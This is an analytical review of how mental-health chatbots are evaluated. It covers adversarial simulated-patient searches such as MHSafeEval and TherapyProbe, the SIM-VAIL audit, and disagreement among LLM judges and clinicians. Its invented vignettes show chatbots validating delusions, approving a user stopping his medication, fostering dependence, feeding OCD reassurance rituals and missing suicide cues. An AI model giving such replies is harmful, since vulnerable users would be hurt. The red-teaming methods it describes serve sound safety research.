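1. A language model plays a patient, based on one of 58 profiles of a person's core beliefs, emotions and habits. It also receives a definition of the target harm and an instruction for drawing it out.
2. The simulated patient and the chatbot under test talk for up to ten turns.
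3. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria, rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 5.
4. If the severity is below 2, a language model works out why the attempt failed and revises the patient's approach, for instance by stressing past failures. The search allows up to five such revisions and stops once the severity reaches 2.

An archive keeps the most severe conversation found for each combination. The system converts severity *S* into a vulnerability score, *V* = (5 − *S*)/4, which runs from 1 for the mildest rating to 0 for the most severe. A new conversation replaces the stored one only if its *V* is lower. Because each combination has its own slot, the search can't succeed by repeatedly finding the same easy failure.

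GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the patient, revised the approach and judged the results. The tested chatbots were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 4 26B, MiniMax M2.5 and MiMo V2 Flash. Newer models have replaced most of these. The researchers left out the largest models because of cost.

The search succeeded in 91.4% of attempts against MiniMax M2.5, the most resistant model, and in 99.7% against Gemma 4. Without revisions, success rates ranged from 52.9% to 87.3%. Dependency induction was among the easiest harms to produce, with a success rate of at least 95.9% against every model. Toxic language was harder to produce, with a success rate of 66.7% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The search succeeded in 97.0% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the judge recorded that the model refused or redirected the patient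 85.9% of the time.

The researchers also reran the search on three models without multi-turn conversation. The success rate fell from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1, and from 97.8% to 50.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They conclude that many failures emerge only in sustained conversation. That may be right, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to fail. If one reply has a 16% chance of failing, ten independent replies have an 83% chance of including at least one failure.

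These rates do not describe ordinary use, since the simulated patients had instructions to provoke the harm. *MHSafeEval* also sets a very low threshold for failure. It counts a severity of 2 as a clinically significant failure, although the judge's instructions label that severity "minimal concern". In one published example at that severity, a client feels lost after a breakup, and the counselor replies that friends and family are probably the best resource and that it's important to lean on them. This counts as inducing dependency because the counselor didn't explore the client's own ability to cope. Many evaluators would consider it a good answer, especially because the chatbot directed the client to other people instead of offering itself as support.

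### One conversation under three schemes

An invented conversation shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Elena has a history of depression and moved to a new city in the spring. She tells a general-purpose chatbot that her sister has postponed a visit again and is obviously ashamed of her. The chatbot replies that it understands, and that it must hurt to have a sister who is ashamed of you. When Elena asks what she should do, it suggests telling her sister not to come at all and drafts the message.

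Elena then mentions that she has stopped taking her antidepressant because she thinks people only need those while they feel bad. The chatbot says it is good that she listens to her body, and asks whether the message should sound firmer. When she writes that she has nobody else to talk to, it promises that it will always be there. She sends the message to her sister, who is hurt and doesn't call for a month.

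| What the chatbot did | Lived experience | Professional ethics | R-MHSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the sister is ashamed | Over-accommodation; reinforced a false belief | Validated an unhealthy belief; deceptive empathy | Enabler of blaming |
| Proposed canceling and drafted the message | Harmful suggestion; friction in a relationship | Imposed a solution | Instigator of blaming |
| Approved of stopping the medication | Misinformation; no impact so far | Exceeded its competence | Enabler of a nonfactual statement |
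| Promised always to be there | Human-like response; emotional attachment | Posed as a companion | Facilitator or enabler of dependency |

Of the three taxonomies, only the lived-experience one covers the month of silence and the reasons Elena was so easily hurt: her depression, her lack of friends in the new city and the late hour. But it depends on what she notices. If someone surveyed her that month, she might complain about losing touch with her sister, or she might still think the chatbot had been right. She would probably not mention the antidepressant unless she had a relapse and connected it with the chat.

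A psychologist applying the ethics code would probably object to the approval of stopping the antidepressant, because a therapist without medical training should refer that question to the prescriber. The code applies whether or not any harm has occurred yet. But it doesn't weight violations by severity, so a simple count would treat saying "I understand" and approving of stopping the medication as equal violations.

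R-MHSafe's labels show the chatbot moving from enabling to instigating. It first goes along with Elena's idea, and one turn later it proposes a step she had not mentioned. This distinction could help a developer, who would need to train an enabling chatbot to object and an instigating one to stop volunteering advice. The labels leave out Elena's depression and what happened with her sister. The ontology of Steenstra and colleagues would record the damaged relationship and any drop in her sense of belonging, but not which reply contributed to them.

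### Choices behind the categories

A scheme can classify harms by what the chatbot does, what happens to the user, or how the user's state changes. Behavior is the easiest to test because it is all in the transcript, and a developer can change it. But the same behavior harmed Leah and merely irritated John, so a list of behaviors can't show how much damage each one does. Impacts ultimately matter most, but they appear late, depend on the person and have many causes. Chandra and colleagues therefore record behavior, impact and context together, but this produces 5,985 possible combinations (19 × 21 × 15), most of which nobody has observed.

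Omissions are also hard to identify, because a rater has to decide what a good therapist would have said at that moment, and therapists differ on this. All three schemes count at least some omissions. The ethics code includes failing to refer a client to someone qualified, the lived-experience list includes incomplete information, and R-MHSafe's enabler role is largely for replies that leave something unchallenged. The three combinations on which *MHSafeEval*'s human raters agreed least all involve the enabler role.

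One of these is gaslighting by an enabler. In the example, a client says that coworkers are leaving her out of meetings on purpose, and the counselor gently encourages her to consider other explanations. R-MHSafe classifies this as a mild case of undermining her grip on reality. Yet looking for other explanations is an ordinary technique in cognitive behavior therapy, and the psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study wanted something similar from the chatbot whose client thought her father wished she had never been born. A chatbot can therefore be marked down for gaslighting if it questions such beliefs, or for over-validation if it accepts them. The right response depends on whether the belief is true, which a rater often can't tell from the transcript.

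The schemes also conflict over empathy. Participants in Chandra and colleagues' workshops wanted chatbots to respond with empathy and validation when a user is struggling, but the practitioners who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues considered it deceptive for a chatbot to say "I hear you." A developer can't fully satisfy both groups, though a chatbot that replies warmly but doesn't claim to have feelings might come close.

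Categories may also overlap, and studies may use the same word for different behaviors. Iftikhar and colleagues use "gaslighting" for, among other things, a chatbot telling users they are causing their own problems, which R-MHSafe classifies as blaming. Chandra and colleagues offered "gaslighting" as an option in their survey but placed such cases under "persuasive behavior" in their taxonomy. Rates of gaslighting from different studies would therefore measure different behaviors. Overlap within a taxonomy does little harm when the aim is to describe a conversation such as Elena's, where most replies fit two entries, but it can distort a total score by counting one bad reply several times.

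### Whether two raters agree

A scheme is of little use for measurement if two people apply it differently. To check its LLM judge, *MHSafeEval* had two experts label 100 sample dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with them 86.8% and 80.0% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The gap arises because most of the dialogues were harmful. The published figures imply that one expert labeled 82 of 91 usable dialogues harmful, so a judge that labeled every dialogue harmful would have matched that expert 90% of the time, more often than the actual judge did. They also imply that the judge flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that this expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the other expert considered harmless. A judge that flags harmless dialogues this often will inflate the success rates of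 a search that stops as soon as the judge flags harm. When a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the same replies, it agreed with the first between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot.

Better instructions may not be enough to make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared scoring guide to rate 360 single replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight factors. The psychiatrists scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure of consistency where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where agreement matters most, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

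In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings coherently. One prioritized safety, another keeping the user engaged, and the third cultural fit. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment. Their raters saw only isolated replies, though, and might disagree less if they could see how the user responded.

Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrower. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation that covers only how chatbots handle suicide risk. Its LLM judge, GPT-4o, reached agreement of 0.76 to 0.81 with clinicians' ratings. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

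## How can a conversation do harm when no single reply looks harmful?

The case for testing whole conversations depends on the idea that harm builds up over time. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compare tests that grade only a chatbot's last message to an alcohol program that treats only people who already have jaundice. Harm could build up in three ways. More turns give a chatbot more chances to fail. The chatbot may also become more likely to fail on each turn as the conversation goes on. Or each reply may be acceptable by itself but harmful in combination with the others. Each possibility needs a different test and remedy, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

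### More chances, rising risk and harmful patterns

Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply on every turn, whatever came before. It has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of getting through 40 turns safely, so about 33% of 40-turn conversations will include at least one harmful reply, even though the chatbot is no worse at the end than at the start. A single-turn test could detect this problem if it were run enough times, but with only 100 prompts there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

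Now suppose the chance of a harmful reply starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each turn, reaching 4.9% on turn 40. About 70% of 40-turn conversations will then include at least one harmful reply. A single-turn test measures only the first turn's 1%, however many times the tester repeats it.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures probably come in runs. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight risky behaviors, such as claiming to have emotions or asking users to stay for the chatbot's own sake. They applied the detectors to 6,237 replies from delusional users' chat logs. When one reply showed a behavior, the next reply showed it again 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as replies did overall.

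When harmful replies come in runs, they reach fewer users, but each affected user gets more of them. If 1,000 conversations of 40 turns contain 400 harmful replies that occur independently, about 330 conversations are affected. If the same 400 replies come in runs of four, at most 100 conversations are affected, but each of those users gets at least four. The runs don't prove that one harmful reply causes the next, since some users may invite such replies throughout a conversation.

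An invented case shows how harm can come from the pattern of a conversation alone. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive doubts and perform rituals to relieve them. Asking for reassurance can be one of these rituals. Daniel has told a chatbot about his OCD. At 6 p.m., he writes that he felt a bump on the drive home and is afraid he hit a cyclist. The chatbot replies that potholes often feel like that, and that a collision would probably have made a noise and left a mark on the car. Daniel checks the car, finds nothing and feels better.

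Twenty minutes later, he writes that the mark might be too small to see. The chatbot replies that hitting a bicycle would rarely leave so little trace. At seven, he asks whether someone would have called the police by now. The chatbot replies that they probably would have, and that he could check the local news to put his mind at rest. He finds nothing there but wonders whether the story hasn't come out yet. At eleven, he describes the bump again and asks what it could have been, and the chatbot repeats its first answer almost word for word.

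That answer was sensible at six o'clock, but by eleven it has become part of Daniel's ritual. Each reply brings him relief, which makes him more likely to ask again, and he never finds out that the doubt would fade if he left it alone. The usual treatment, exposure and response prevention, has patients face the doubt without carrying out the ritual. A therapist using it might have pointed out at seven that he had now asked three times and the relief never lasted, and suggested leaving the question open until morning.

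A tester who counted the turns before the first *boundary failure* (a reply that oversteps the chatbot's proper role) would find no such failure in Daniel's conversation. Rewording the replies wouldn't help much, because the chatbot has to detect the repetition.

A reply can also look harmless because the fact that makes it dangerous came up much earlier. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries and found that users had usually already disclosed the relevant fact, such as an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT used these disclosures to personalize its advice but didn't add warnings or a referral. Unlike in Daniel's case, a single reply is at fault here, and anyone who reads it next to the disclosure can see why.

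### How support turns into harm

Chatbots tend to support their users partly because developers train them, once they can produce text, to give the kinds of replies people prefer, and people like to feel understood. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, suggest that this training reinforces habits that help most users but can feed the processes that keep a mental illness going. They call the result a *vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop*. Agreement that does little damage when someone is choosing a sofa can do a lot when he thinks the neighbors are sending him signals.

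Sycophancy can strengthen a false belief in small steps. Suppose a woman writes that her colleagues might be monitoring her, and the chatbot replies that her suspicion makes sense given what she has noticed. Her next message treats the monitoring as a fact and asks why they are doing it. The chatbot bases its next reply on a transcript in which both sides have accepted the monitoring, so suggesting motives fits the conversation better than going back to the evidence. She takes that answer as further confirmation. If conversations work like this, the risk rises with each turn because each reply starts from a more distorted premise than the last.

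A careful reply accepts the feeling without accepting the belief, for example by acknowledging that being watched would be frightening while asking what else might explain what she saw. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested whether models do this, using matched conversations in which a user became more distressed, with or without a delusion. Every model failed less than 6% of the time when there was no delusion. When there was one, the models split into two groups. One was safer, while the more vulnerable group still sounded empathic but validated the belief along with the distress. Two small open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, almost stopped intervening. GPT-5.5 stayed empathic without going along with the delusion, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe but more dismissive.

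A chatbot may be able to correct itself if it tracks the *trajectory*, meaning how a risk score or the user's state changes from turn to turn. *AI Psychosis* (2026) measured delusion-related language in simulated conversations. This language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took the user's current score into account.

A person can also come to depend on a chatbot. It answers at once, at any hour, and can stay on one subject indefinitely, so someone who fears rejection may find it easier to talk to than a friend. The more he confides in it, the less practice he gets with other people, and the harder they become to approach. Long talks about one problem can turn into *co-rumination*, repeated shared discussion that deepens distress without moving toward a solution.

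A test of opening replies would miss much of this harm. Morrin and colleagues cite research in which relational behaviors, such as empathy and explicit talk about the relationship, usually first appeared after the second turn and then snowballed. Dependence also shows mostly in the user's life outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

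### Reliability in long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

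In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot because long ones tended to drift from the intended tone. Morrin and colleagues describe this episode and cite two more general findings. An analysis of over 200,000 simulated conversations found that language models performed worse over several turns than in one. Other research found "context rot", a decline in performance as the input gets longer. A model that loses track of a task over a long conversation may also lose track of a safety rule, though neither finding is specific to therapy.

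Researchers can test the effect of a longer history by keeping the user's latest message the same and varying how much conversation comes before it. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with delusional users' chat logs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The added messages changed both the length and the content of the conversation, so either could have caused the increase.

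A longer history doesn't affect every model in the same way. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models on a user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They compared replies to the first message with replies after 50 and 116 turns. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were riskier than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the study with showing that models respond differently to accumulated context, but criticizes its small number of models and loosely controlled script. A long history could even help a good model, since it contains more evidence that something is wrong.

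In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult, long conversations. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI's graph shows the August version of GPT-5 getting worse as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 95% refers to single replies or whole conversations, which greatly affects how many users would see a failure.

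OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still fails. The tests are OpenAI's own, and the company still describes risk that emerges over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

### The SIM-VAIL audit

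Weilnhammer and colleagues built an automated audit, SIM-VAIL, to search for vulnerability-amplifying loops in many kinds of users. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six intents, meaning what the user wants from the chatbot:

- confirmation of a distorted belief
- permission for, or help with, a risky action
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- a close and exclusive bond with the chatbot
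- agreement that the symptoms are nothing serious
- admiration for suffering or an extreme state of mind

This gave 30 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each one in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. No conversation ran longer than ten turns.

Two LLM judges then scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. Concerning behavior and therapeutic quality are general dimensions. The other 11 cover specific problems, including sycophancy, reinforcing beliefs, enabling self-harm, encouraging dependence and giving unsafe medical advice. Claude Opus 4.5 read each whole conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately, without seeing the turns before it.

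The results varied with the vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | What the simulated user is like | Concerning behavior | Rise over the conversation | Harm leaned toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Sees threats or hidden meaning in neutral events | Highest | Steep | Harm to others, stigma |
| Mania | Overconfident, impulsive, sleeping little | Highest | Steep | Harm to others, stigma |
| Depression | Hopeless, withdrawn, self-blaming | Intermediate | Gradual | Dependence, avoidance, reassurance |
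| Insecure attachment | Afraid of abandonment | Intermediate | Gradual | Dependence, avoidance, reassurance |
| OCD | Has intrusive thoughts and can't tolerate uncertainty | Lowest | Gradual | Dependence, avoidance, reassurance |

The chatbots' behavior was most concerning when users sought admiration for an extreme state, emotional reliance or help with risky actions, and least concerning when they sought reassurance. Users with OCD who sought reassurance, as Daniel did, therefore had both the lowest-scoring vulnerability and the lowest-scoring intent. The chatbots may have handled these users well, but ten turns in one sitting may also be too few to show the damage from a months-long ritual.

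Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. The other chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have superseded all nine. In most model families, the newer version scored better than the older one, but not in Grok's. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found the opposite trend in real use, with the rate of high-risk replies rising from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. But its users weren't assigned to models at random, so they may have asked the newer ones harder questions.

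Claude Sonnet 4.5's top score may reflect bias, since Anthropic's models also played the users and judged the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore retested it with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that shared origins don't explain the result, but they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original audit, so it's unclear how the others would have scored with GPT-5. They also found that models rate their own output 0.9 points more leniently than other judges do. This leniency doesn't affect the whole-conversation scores, but it could affect the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5's individual turns, which the model judged itself.

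As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. The instructions limited these conversations to everyday matters, such as postponing a difficult email. A chatbot could therefore be just as agreeable in both conditions but do less harm in the control, because agreeing that a user can put off an email is less dangerous than agreeing that they can put off taking medication.

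### One kind of risk or several

Weilnhammer and colleagues used principal component analysis, which combines scores that rise and fall together into a smaller number of components, to check whether the 13 scores measure different things. The first component accounted for 62.4% of the variation between conversations. It runs from good therapeutic quality at one end to concerning behavior, sycophancy, belief reinforcement and help with risky actions at the other. It correlated at 0.97 with the score for concerning behavior, so that score alone captures most of what the judge recorded.

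The second component accounted for 8.5% of the variation and separates dependence, avoidance and reassurance from stigma and harm to others. That is little more than the 7.7% that each of the 13 scores would account for if they were unrelated, so the data show one large general factor and some smaller differences in the kind of harm. Still, Weilnhammer and colleagues have a point when they argue that risk has many dimensions and that a single ranking of chatbots can mislead, because two chatbots with the same average may fail different users.

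### How well the judge agrees with doctors

To check the scores for individual turns, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States gave 488 ratings of how concerning the chatbot's reply was, covering 375 turns. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same turn, their ratings correlated with each other at 0.41.

The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but the doctors agreed only modestly with each other. Most did not disclose a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners, so mental health specialists might have agreed more. The doctors saw each turn in isolation, so their ratings can't validate the judge's ratings of whole conversations. To check those, the first author, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the conversations himself. His agreement with the judge was higher (0.73 on a scale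 where 1 is perfect), but he had helped design the audit.

### Four kinds of trajectory

Across all the conversations, the scores for concerning behavior rose from turn to turn. The researchers used a clustering method to sort the trajectories into four types:

- *Low risk*: the score barely rises.
- *Gradual escalation*: the score climbs over several turns.
- *Early escalation*: the score jumps after the first turn and stays high.
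- *Recovery*: the score rises and then falls.

The types overlap considerably. On a measure of separation where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping groups, four groups scored 0.32 and three scored 0.31. The four types are therefore better understood as convenient labels than as distinct ways for a conversation to go wrong. Still, the recovery type shows that a chatbot can correct its course, which a test that stops at the first failure would miss.

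### Changing one message

To find out what makes the score rise, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments. In each conversation, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behavior. They then changed one message and compared the result with an unchanged copy of the conversation.

In the first experiment, researchers rewrote the user's message just before each concerning reply, keeping the user's voice and situation but putting less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's new replies were much less concerning. The published statistics imply a large shift, about 1.7 standard deviations of the differences between paired replies. The concerning replies therefore depended heavily on what the user had just written.

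In the second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the simulated user and the chatbot continue for five more turns. The chatbot's next reply was about 0.4 standard deviations less concerning than in the unchanged copy of the conversation. Over all five turns, the average difference was 0.41 points on the 10-point scale.

The second result matters more for whether harm accumulates, because it shows that one bad reply makes later replies worse. The clustering that Akpinar and colleagues found couldn't establish this. But the effect is small. A drop of 0.41 points would take a chatbot from 7 to about 6.6, which is still concerning. The researchers found no significant fading over the five turns, but they didn't look beyond that. The simulated user was also still instructed to draw out a failure, so it may have pushed the chatbot back toward one. A real user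 might have calmed down after a safer reply, which would make the benefit larger.

The experiments covered only conversations that had already gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only two of these, and the researchers left it out. The article's text gives 518 conversations and a figure caption gives 482, with no explanation for the difference.

### Does the risk really accumulate?

Two features of SIM-VAIL could make risk appear to accumulate when it doesn't. The simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot toward a failure, and the conversation could stop once the chatbot failed. *K-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for high-risk conversations about mental health, lists the early stopping and the ten-turn limit among SIM-VAIL's weaknesses.

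Stopping at success can produce a rising trajectory by chance. Suppose a chatbot scores 1 on most turns and 8 on a random tenth of them, without getting worse over time. If each conversation stops at the first 8, a typical record might read 1, 1, 1, 8. This looks like escalation only because the record leaves out the fifth turn, which would probably have scored 1. To sort the trajectories into types, the researchers also filled in missing turns by repeating the last score. The record then becomes 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, which looks like lasting harm.

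The repeated scores may also have affected the main statistical test. Its results list 7,289 degrees of freedom, which should be smaller than the number of scores analyzed, but the conversations had only 6,329 turns. Ten scores for each of the 810 conversations would make 8,100, so the test may have included the repeated scores.

The researchers checked the effect of early stopping by continuing 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average whole-conversation score rose by 0.23 points, but this proves little because a judge who reads the whole transcript still sees the original failure. The stronger evidence is that 83.5% of conversations kept their trajectory type. If the stopping rule had merely caught chatbots at a random peak, many more conversations should have moved to the recovery type.

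The number of continued conversations also suggests that the simulated user often stopped for other reasons. If 766 conversations ended early, at most 44 ran to ten turns, so at least 46 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations must have ended early, even though the model almost never failed. Early stopping probably exaggerates the rise in risk but doesn't explain all of it.

The simulated user's instructions to draw out failures are a bigger problem, and continuing the conversations doesn't solve it because those instructions stayed the same. A user trying to get a chatbot to endorse a delusion will probably push harder on turn 8 than on turn 2, so the chatbot's replies could get worse just because the user's messages became more forceful. The first experiment supports this explanation, since a gentler message produced a much safer reply. The healthy controls had similar instructions and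 lower scores, so the instructions alone don't guarantee failure, but those conversations had lower stakes.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations by sending the same message early and late in a conversation. *DelusionEval* came close by varying the history before a fixed message, and found more failures with a longer history. This result and SIM-VAIL's second experiment are fair evidence that risk can rise during a conversation even when the user doesn't push harder. SIM-VAIL can't show how fast risk rises for ordinary users.

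SIM-VAIL provides much less evidence of harm that comes only from the pattern of replies. Its judge scored each turn without the earlier conversation, so a rising score means that individual turns looked worse. If a judge had scored Daniel's conversation this way, the scores might have stayed flat. The average turn score also correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, which suggests that most harmful conversations contained replies that looked harmful on their own. Weilnhammer and colleagues don't report how many conversations scored low on every turn but high as a whole, a count that would test for harmful patterns using data they already have.

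### Supportive replies that add up

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) looked for this kind of pattern more directly. It tested MentalLaMA-13B, Mental Health Mistral-7B and ChatCounselor, three small open models adapted for mental health that are far weaker than current commercial chatbots. On 50 direct statements of suicidal intent, the models gave suitable crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time, respectively.

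The researchers then had another model, Llama 3 8B, play patients in longer conversations. On each turn, the patient followed one of six strategies, such as seeking validation, testing the chatbot's boundaries or expressing more distress. A search program tried different sequences of strategies and returned more often to those that had led to failures, which a separate model, MentalLaMA-7B, detected. Across 18 pairings of six patients with the three chatbots, the search found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to fail, while choosing strategies at random found 29.

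| Type of failure | What happens | Number found | Detector's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation spiral | Repeated validation reinforces negative beliefs | 19 | 0.73 |
| Missed crisis signals | The chatbot overlooks indirect signs of danger | 15 | 0.82 |
| Empathy fatigue | Replies become mechanical | 12 | 0.64 |
| Boundary erosion | The chatbot encourages intimacy or dependence | 9 | 0.68 |
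| Harmful guidance | The chatbot gives unsafe advice | 6 | 0.79 |
| Alliance rupture | Small misunderstandings destroy trust | 6 | 0.69 |

The most common pattern was the validation spiral. A user says that everything feels hopeless, and the chatbot replies that this sounds difficult and is understandable. The user feels heard and reveals something worse, and the chatbot validates that too. By turns 12 to 15, the user is more hopeless than at the start, and the chatbot has never suggested another way to see the situation or anything that might help. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang argue that each reply is appropriate and only the trajectory of the conversation is harmful.

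The published example shows a series of kind replies adding up to harm, but it also shows a chatbot missing a crisis. By the fifth turn, the user has said that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot replies that feeling like a burden is painful and understandable, and doesn't ask about suicide. A competent reviewer would fail that reply on its own.

The study also can't show that validation made the patients worse. Under its rules, empathic replies lower a patient's distress and raise trust. But the search favored whatever produced failures, and one of its available strategies was to have the patient express more distress, so the patient's growing hopelessness may have come from the search rather than the chatbot. The study does show that these chatbots kept validating while the patient got worse, which is a serious failure whatever caused the decline.

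The counts are also uncertain. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that human raters confirmed, so a precision of 0.73 suggests that about 5 of the 19 validation spirals were false alarms. More of them may be false alarms, because the search, like the one in *MHSafeEval*, treats false alarms as successes. Two psychologists and a counselor reviewed 12 of the transcripts without seeing the labels. The sample included only two validation spirals, which all three reviewers found concerning and rated 3.8 out of 5 for severity on average. One psychologist compared the pattern to people who use journaling apps without guidance and end up "practicing hopelessness".

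Chandra, Navneet and Zhang recommend that developers track how often a chatbot only validates. After a set number of such replies in a row, the chatbot would have to offer a new perspective or a way of coping. They don't propose a number, and the right one would depend on the user. Someone whose mother died last week may want to be heard for an hour, and a chatbot that switched to coping strategies after the third message would seem not to be listening.

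## Why do chatbots fail to escalate a crisis as a conversation unfolds?

In the *TherapyProbe* example, the chatbot sympathized with a user who felt like a burden but never asked about suicide. This is one of several ways a chatbot can fail to escalate a crisis. To get a user to outside help, it has to notice a cue, connect it with earlier cues, ask about it, act on the answer, and keep to that action if the user objects. Steenstra and Bickmore's four-step crisis plan starts with asking, so it leaves out noticing and connecting cues.

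An invented conversation shows how each step can fail. Owen, who is 20, asks a general-purpose chatbot how to withdraw from university, and it explains the usual forms and deadlines. Two turns later, he asks for help writing a message to offer his guitar to a friend, because he won't be needing it. The chatbot writes a cheerful message. It misses a warning sign, because people who plan to kill themselves sometimes give away things they love.

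Owen then asks how to find his dog a permanent home by Friday. Many people give up a course, a guitar or a dog for ordinary reasons, so a chatbot that considers only the latest message will suggest some shelters. If it connected the three requests, it would ask what is happening on Friday. When Owen adds that he is tired and none of this will matter next week, the chatbot replies that he sounds exhausted and could use a quiet weekend. This reply acknowledges his distress but doesn't ask whether he is thinking about suicide.

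If the chatbot does ask and Owen says yes, it may still fail to act. It might tell him only that he isn't alone and that talking to someone can help. A better reply would give him a crisis line number and ask whether his roommate could sit with him. Owen might answer that he was being dramatic and doesn't want anybody involved. If the chatbot then apologizes for overreacting and goes back to talking about the dog, it withdraws the referral while he is in as much danger as before. It could instead accept that he is annoyed, repeat the number and ask what he would be willing to do tonight.

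If a chatbot got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five only 59% of the time. A test that records only whether a crisis line appeared gives the same result for a chatbot that overlooked the guitar and one that asked the right question and then did nothing, even though they need different fixes.

### Noticing cues and connecting them

Many people in danger are as indirect as Owen. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Grin Lord, chief executive of the AI testing company Mpathic, says that most people show their risk "through subtle behaviors over time". Lord says these behaviors are obvious to human clinicians.

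Researchers at Emory University have tested whether models can follow such cues. They began with *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and child abuse, and tests whether models can tell past crises from ongoing ones. In their later benchmark, CRADLE-Dialogue, the signs of a crisis emerge over several turns of conversation. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) report in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* that models perform significantly worse on dialogues and struggle to track risk as the context changes.

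The amount of earlier conversation also matters. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, only some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, at different depths in eight transcripts, five of them from psychotherapy. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then classified each statement. The deepest insertion point for the full group was after 200 speaker turns, or about 100 exchanges, because the study counts each person's contribution as one turn.

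The researchers used F1 to score how well clinicians and models detected suicidal thoughts. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 speaker turns. Scores fell in every model family as the conversation went on. Larger and newer models scored higher but also declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 speaker turns.

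Kalinich and colleagues tested the twelve best models in conversations of up to 1,500 speaker turns. Performance depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length, and it dropped most after adversarial material. When the researchers repeated the instructions, the models typically recovered 89% of the performance they had lost on the therapy transcripts. This suggests that the models could still recognize suicidal language and that much of the decline came from losing track of the task. But these models had instructions to look for suicidal language. Users don't normally give a chatbot that task, so the study probably overstates how well chatbots notice cues in ordinary use.

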